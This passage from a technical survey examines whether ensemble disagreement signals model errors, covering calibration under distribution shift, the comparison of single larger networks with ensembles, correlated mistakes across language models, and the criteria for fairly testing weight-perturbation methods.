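Classifiers become less accurate when their inputs differ from the training data, and their confidence should fall to match. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) checked whether it does in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by training classifiers on ordinary data and testing them on increasingly distorted data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. In Criteo, a dataset for predicting clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

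Their trained ensembles had ten members. The table shows the ECE for the median distorted test set and at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distorted sets exceeded:

| Test data | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
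| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Criteo, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

On photographs, the ensemble's advantage was clearest where calibration was worst. At the upper quartile, its calibration error was between half and two-thirds of dropout's, even though dropout averaged 128 predictions per photograph and the ensemble averaged ten. The first five members provided most of the gain. On the advertisements, dropout was better calibrated, but the ensemble had the lowest median Brier score.

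The ensemble also did best on text. Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on ten newsgroups and tested it on messages from ten others. Only the ensemble's predictions were consistently more spread out on the unfamiliar messages. Variational inference, which learns noise around a single solution, beat the ensemble on heavily rotated or shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers had trouble making it work on ImageNet.

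Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In another test, the classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, and the test data included sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble again performed best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

These results support averaging the members' predictions, but they don't test how informative the disagreement is.

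### Disagreement in foundation models

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2022) tested ensemble disagreement on a synthetic string task, arithmetic problems in ordinary language, and question answering, moving the inputs step by step away from the training distribution. Disagreement improved the prediction of uncertainty over using a single model's likelihood alone.

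This is evidence that disagreement can serve as a warning. But the ensemble uses several times as much computation as a single model the size of one of its members, so a larger single model would be a stronger baseline.

### Could one larger network do the same?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, made that comparison for image classifiers. They measured the uncertainty of a set of probabilities by

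$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability. As with entropy, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \text{Var}$$

Var is the variance of each class's probability across the members, summed over the classes. If three members answer a yes-or-no question with probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.25 for "yes", the total uncertainty is 0.48, of which 0.317 comes from the members' own uncertainty and 0.163 from their disagreement.

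If disagreement detects something that a single network can't, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones even when the individual members are equally unsure about both. Abe and colleagues checked this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were either distorted photographs or photographs of the same classes from other collections.

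The members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, but the gap almost disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average uncertainty across members. The remaining gap was either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The extra disagreement therefore came with extra uncertainty in each network's own probabilities, which a user could see without an ensemble.

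All the unfamiliar images behind this finding belonged to classes that the networks had learned, unlike the house numbers on which Fort and colleagues measured disagreement. The finding also doesn't show whether disagreement helps separate right answers from wrong ones among equally familiar images. Finally, it concerns ensembles of classifiers, where each member gives probabilities. Many embedding models and robot policies give none, so they may have no single-model uncertainty to use in place of disagreement.

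Abe and colleagues also showed that the Brier score of a classifier ensemble's averaged prediction is lower than its members' average Brier score by exactly Var, the measure of their disagreement. In the example above, averaging reduces the Brier score from 0.483 to 0.320 if the correct answer is "yes" and from 0.883 to 0.720 if it is "no", a reduction of 0.163 either way. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps, but not whether the averaged answer is right.

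A single larger network can improve predictions nearly as much as an ensemble. Four ResNet-18 networks together had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs, and one much wider network had almost identical scores. For each photograph, Abe and colleagues computed how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer photographs. Some correlation is inevitable because the improvements share a baseline, but comparing two ensembles with matched performance gave similar results.

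Across 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, accuracy on familiar images predicted accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, including those that combined different network designs, so an ensemble was about as accurate on unfamiliar images as a single network that matched it on familiar ones.

An earlier experiment by Ovadia and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network did not make it more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy distortion. Both results can hold if the doubled network was still weaker than the ensemble on ordinary photographs, because Abe and colleagues claim equality only for networks that match the ensemble on those photographs. They concede that training such a network isn't always easy, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance.

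They also warn against assuming that an ensemble's disagreement is a reliable baseline for uncertainty when the correct answers are missing. Researchers make that assumption whenever they judge a substitute only by how closely it resembles an ensemble.

### Models that share a mistake

Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and fall evenly on the three wrong options, both models are wrong on 9% of the questions. They agree on 52% of the questions, and 6% of those shared answers are wrong. If both are instead wrong on 20% of the questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on 72% of the questions, but 17% of the shared answers are wrong.

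*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 language models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The regression for the 71 models predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

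Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers correct when they matched its own. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. Similarly, if researchers score a substitute only by how closely it matches a trained ensemble, it can get credit for repeating the ensemble's mistakes.

Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, although weaker models may also have lowered its score.

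Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be even more misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The largest of the three models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Its answers matched more often than the mid-sized model's but were no more accurate. In a small exploratory check, GPT and Claude models also shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

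These studies compare models from different developers or repeated answers from one model. The members of a trained ensemble have the same data and design, and often the same pretraining, so they share more causes of error than models from different developers do.

An ensemble of ten members shows the consequence. Suppose that their training text repeatedly implies that Zurich is the capital of Switzerland, is correct about Madrid, and rarely mentions Yamoussoukro, the official capital of Ivory Coast. The members answer whether each city is its country's capital:

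| City | Members' probability of "yes" | Correct answer | Mutual information | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Ten at 0.97 | No | 0 | 3.51 |
| Madrid | Ten at 0.97 | Yes | 0 | 0.03 |
| Yamoussoukro | Five at 0.97, five at 0.03 | Yes | 0.558 | 0.69 |

The ensemble's wrong answer about Zurich and its correct answer about Madrid have the same uncertainty, whether we measure it by disagreement or total entropy. A perturbed ensemble that also showed no disagreement about Zurich would match the trained one perfectly on that question. If a better method gave Zurich a higher uncertainty score than Madrid, comparing its ranking with the ensemble's would not count this as an improvement.

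### Questions with several valid answers

A model that spreads its probability over several answers is missing some knowledge if the question has only one valid answer, but the spread may be correct if the question has several. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that uncertainty estimators for language models work well on unambiguous questions but fall close to chance on ambiguous ones. According to Khan and T, this includes ensemble-based estimators.

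To test this, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, with a reference probability for each valid answer. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) explains that the probabilities for MAQA\* come from how often each valid answer appears with the question's keywords in three text collections. These counts don't depend on any model's predictions. But they measure how often people write about an answer, so a famous answer gets more probability than an equally valid but obscure one.

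An ensemble can disagree more when its average forecast is better. Suppose a question has two valid answers that should each get a probability of 50%. If one member gives them 90% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 90%, their average is exactly right, but their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is 0.368 nats. If both members give 90% and 10%, the average is wrong but the mutual information is 0.

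Khan and T chose multiple-choice benchmarks with one intended answer per question, partly because of such findings. TokUR's mathematics problems also have one correct answer each. Good results on these tests may not carry over to open-ended requests.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test measures how well the substitute and a trained ensemble each predict actual errors, so the substitute gets credit for detecting errors that the ensemble misses.

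The comparison also needs a baseline that recalibrates a simple confidence score on separate labelled examples. The raw confidence of Khan and T's smaller language model had an ECE of 18.1%. Recalibrating the model with its entropy alone reduced this to 3.2%. Adding disagreement between the two precisions gave 2.0%, but the margins of error overlapped. Three confidence measures without disagreement gave 1.4%. Without such a baseline, a study could attribute an improvement to weight perturbations when recalibration alone would have produced it with no extra forward passes.

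Testing confident answers separately also helps, because shared false beliefs often appear among them. On the third of questions where it was most confident, the smaller model was wrong 29.5% of the time. Asking again with the options reordered detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for disagreement with the rougher copy.

Researchers should set σ without looking at the test labels. Lee and Har's best σ was six times as large in the simulator as on the real robot, so reporting results at the best σ for each test can overstate the performance a user would get. Park and colleagues' spread rule avoids this problem. Tuning σ on separate labelled examples, as PEP does, is also fair if a user would have such examples.

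Some test inputs should come from outside the training distribution, because a test on familiar inputs alone can miss most of an ensemble's advantage. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, most methods had similar calibration on lightly distorted photographs, and the ensemble became better calibrated than the others only as the distortion increased.

Finally, each method should use the same amount of computation at prediction time. Ten noisy copies should be compared with ten trained members, and with a larger single model that takes as long to run. Quint's simulator test didn't meet this condition, because it compared 50 corrected copies with five trained networks.

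The main tests of weight perturbation meet different parts of this standard:

| What researchers perturbed | Tests detection of errors | Trained ensemble | Simple comparison | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers (PEP) | No, mainly likelihood and calibration | Yes | Temperature scaling | One small test |
| Embedding models | Yes, through later tasks | Yes, but with a different target | Norm and distance | Other image datasets |
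| LoRA adapters (TFB) | No, mainly likelihood and calibration | Adapters on shared weights | The original adapter | Other question sets |
| Small language models (rounding) | Yes | No | Entropy | Other subject areas |
| Robot policies | Yes | No | Repeated sampling | Changed objects and surroundings |

Few of the studies both include a trained ensemble and test whether disagreement can be used to detect errors. The embedding study does both, but it would need to score its two ensembles against the same target to compare them. For language models, the PolyPythias runs could serve as the trained ensemble.
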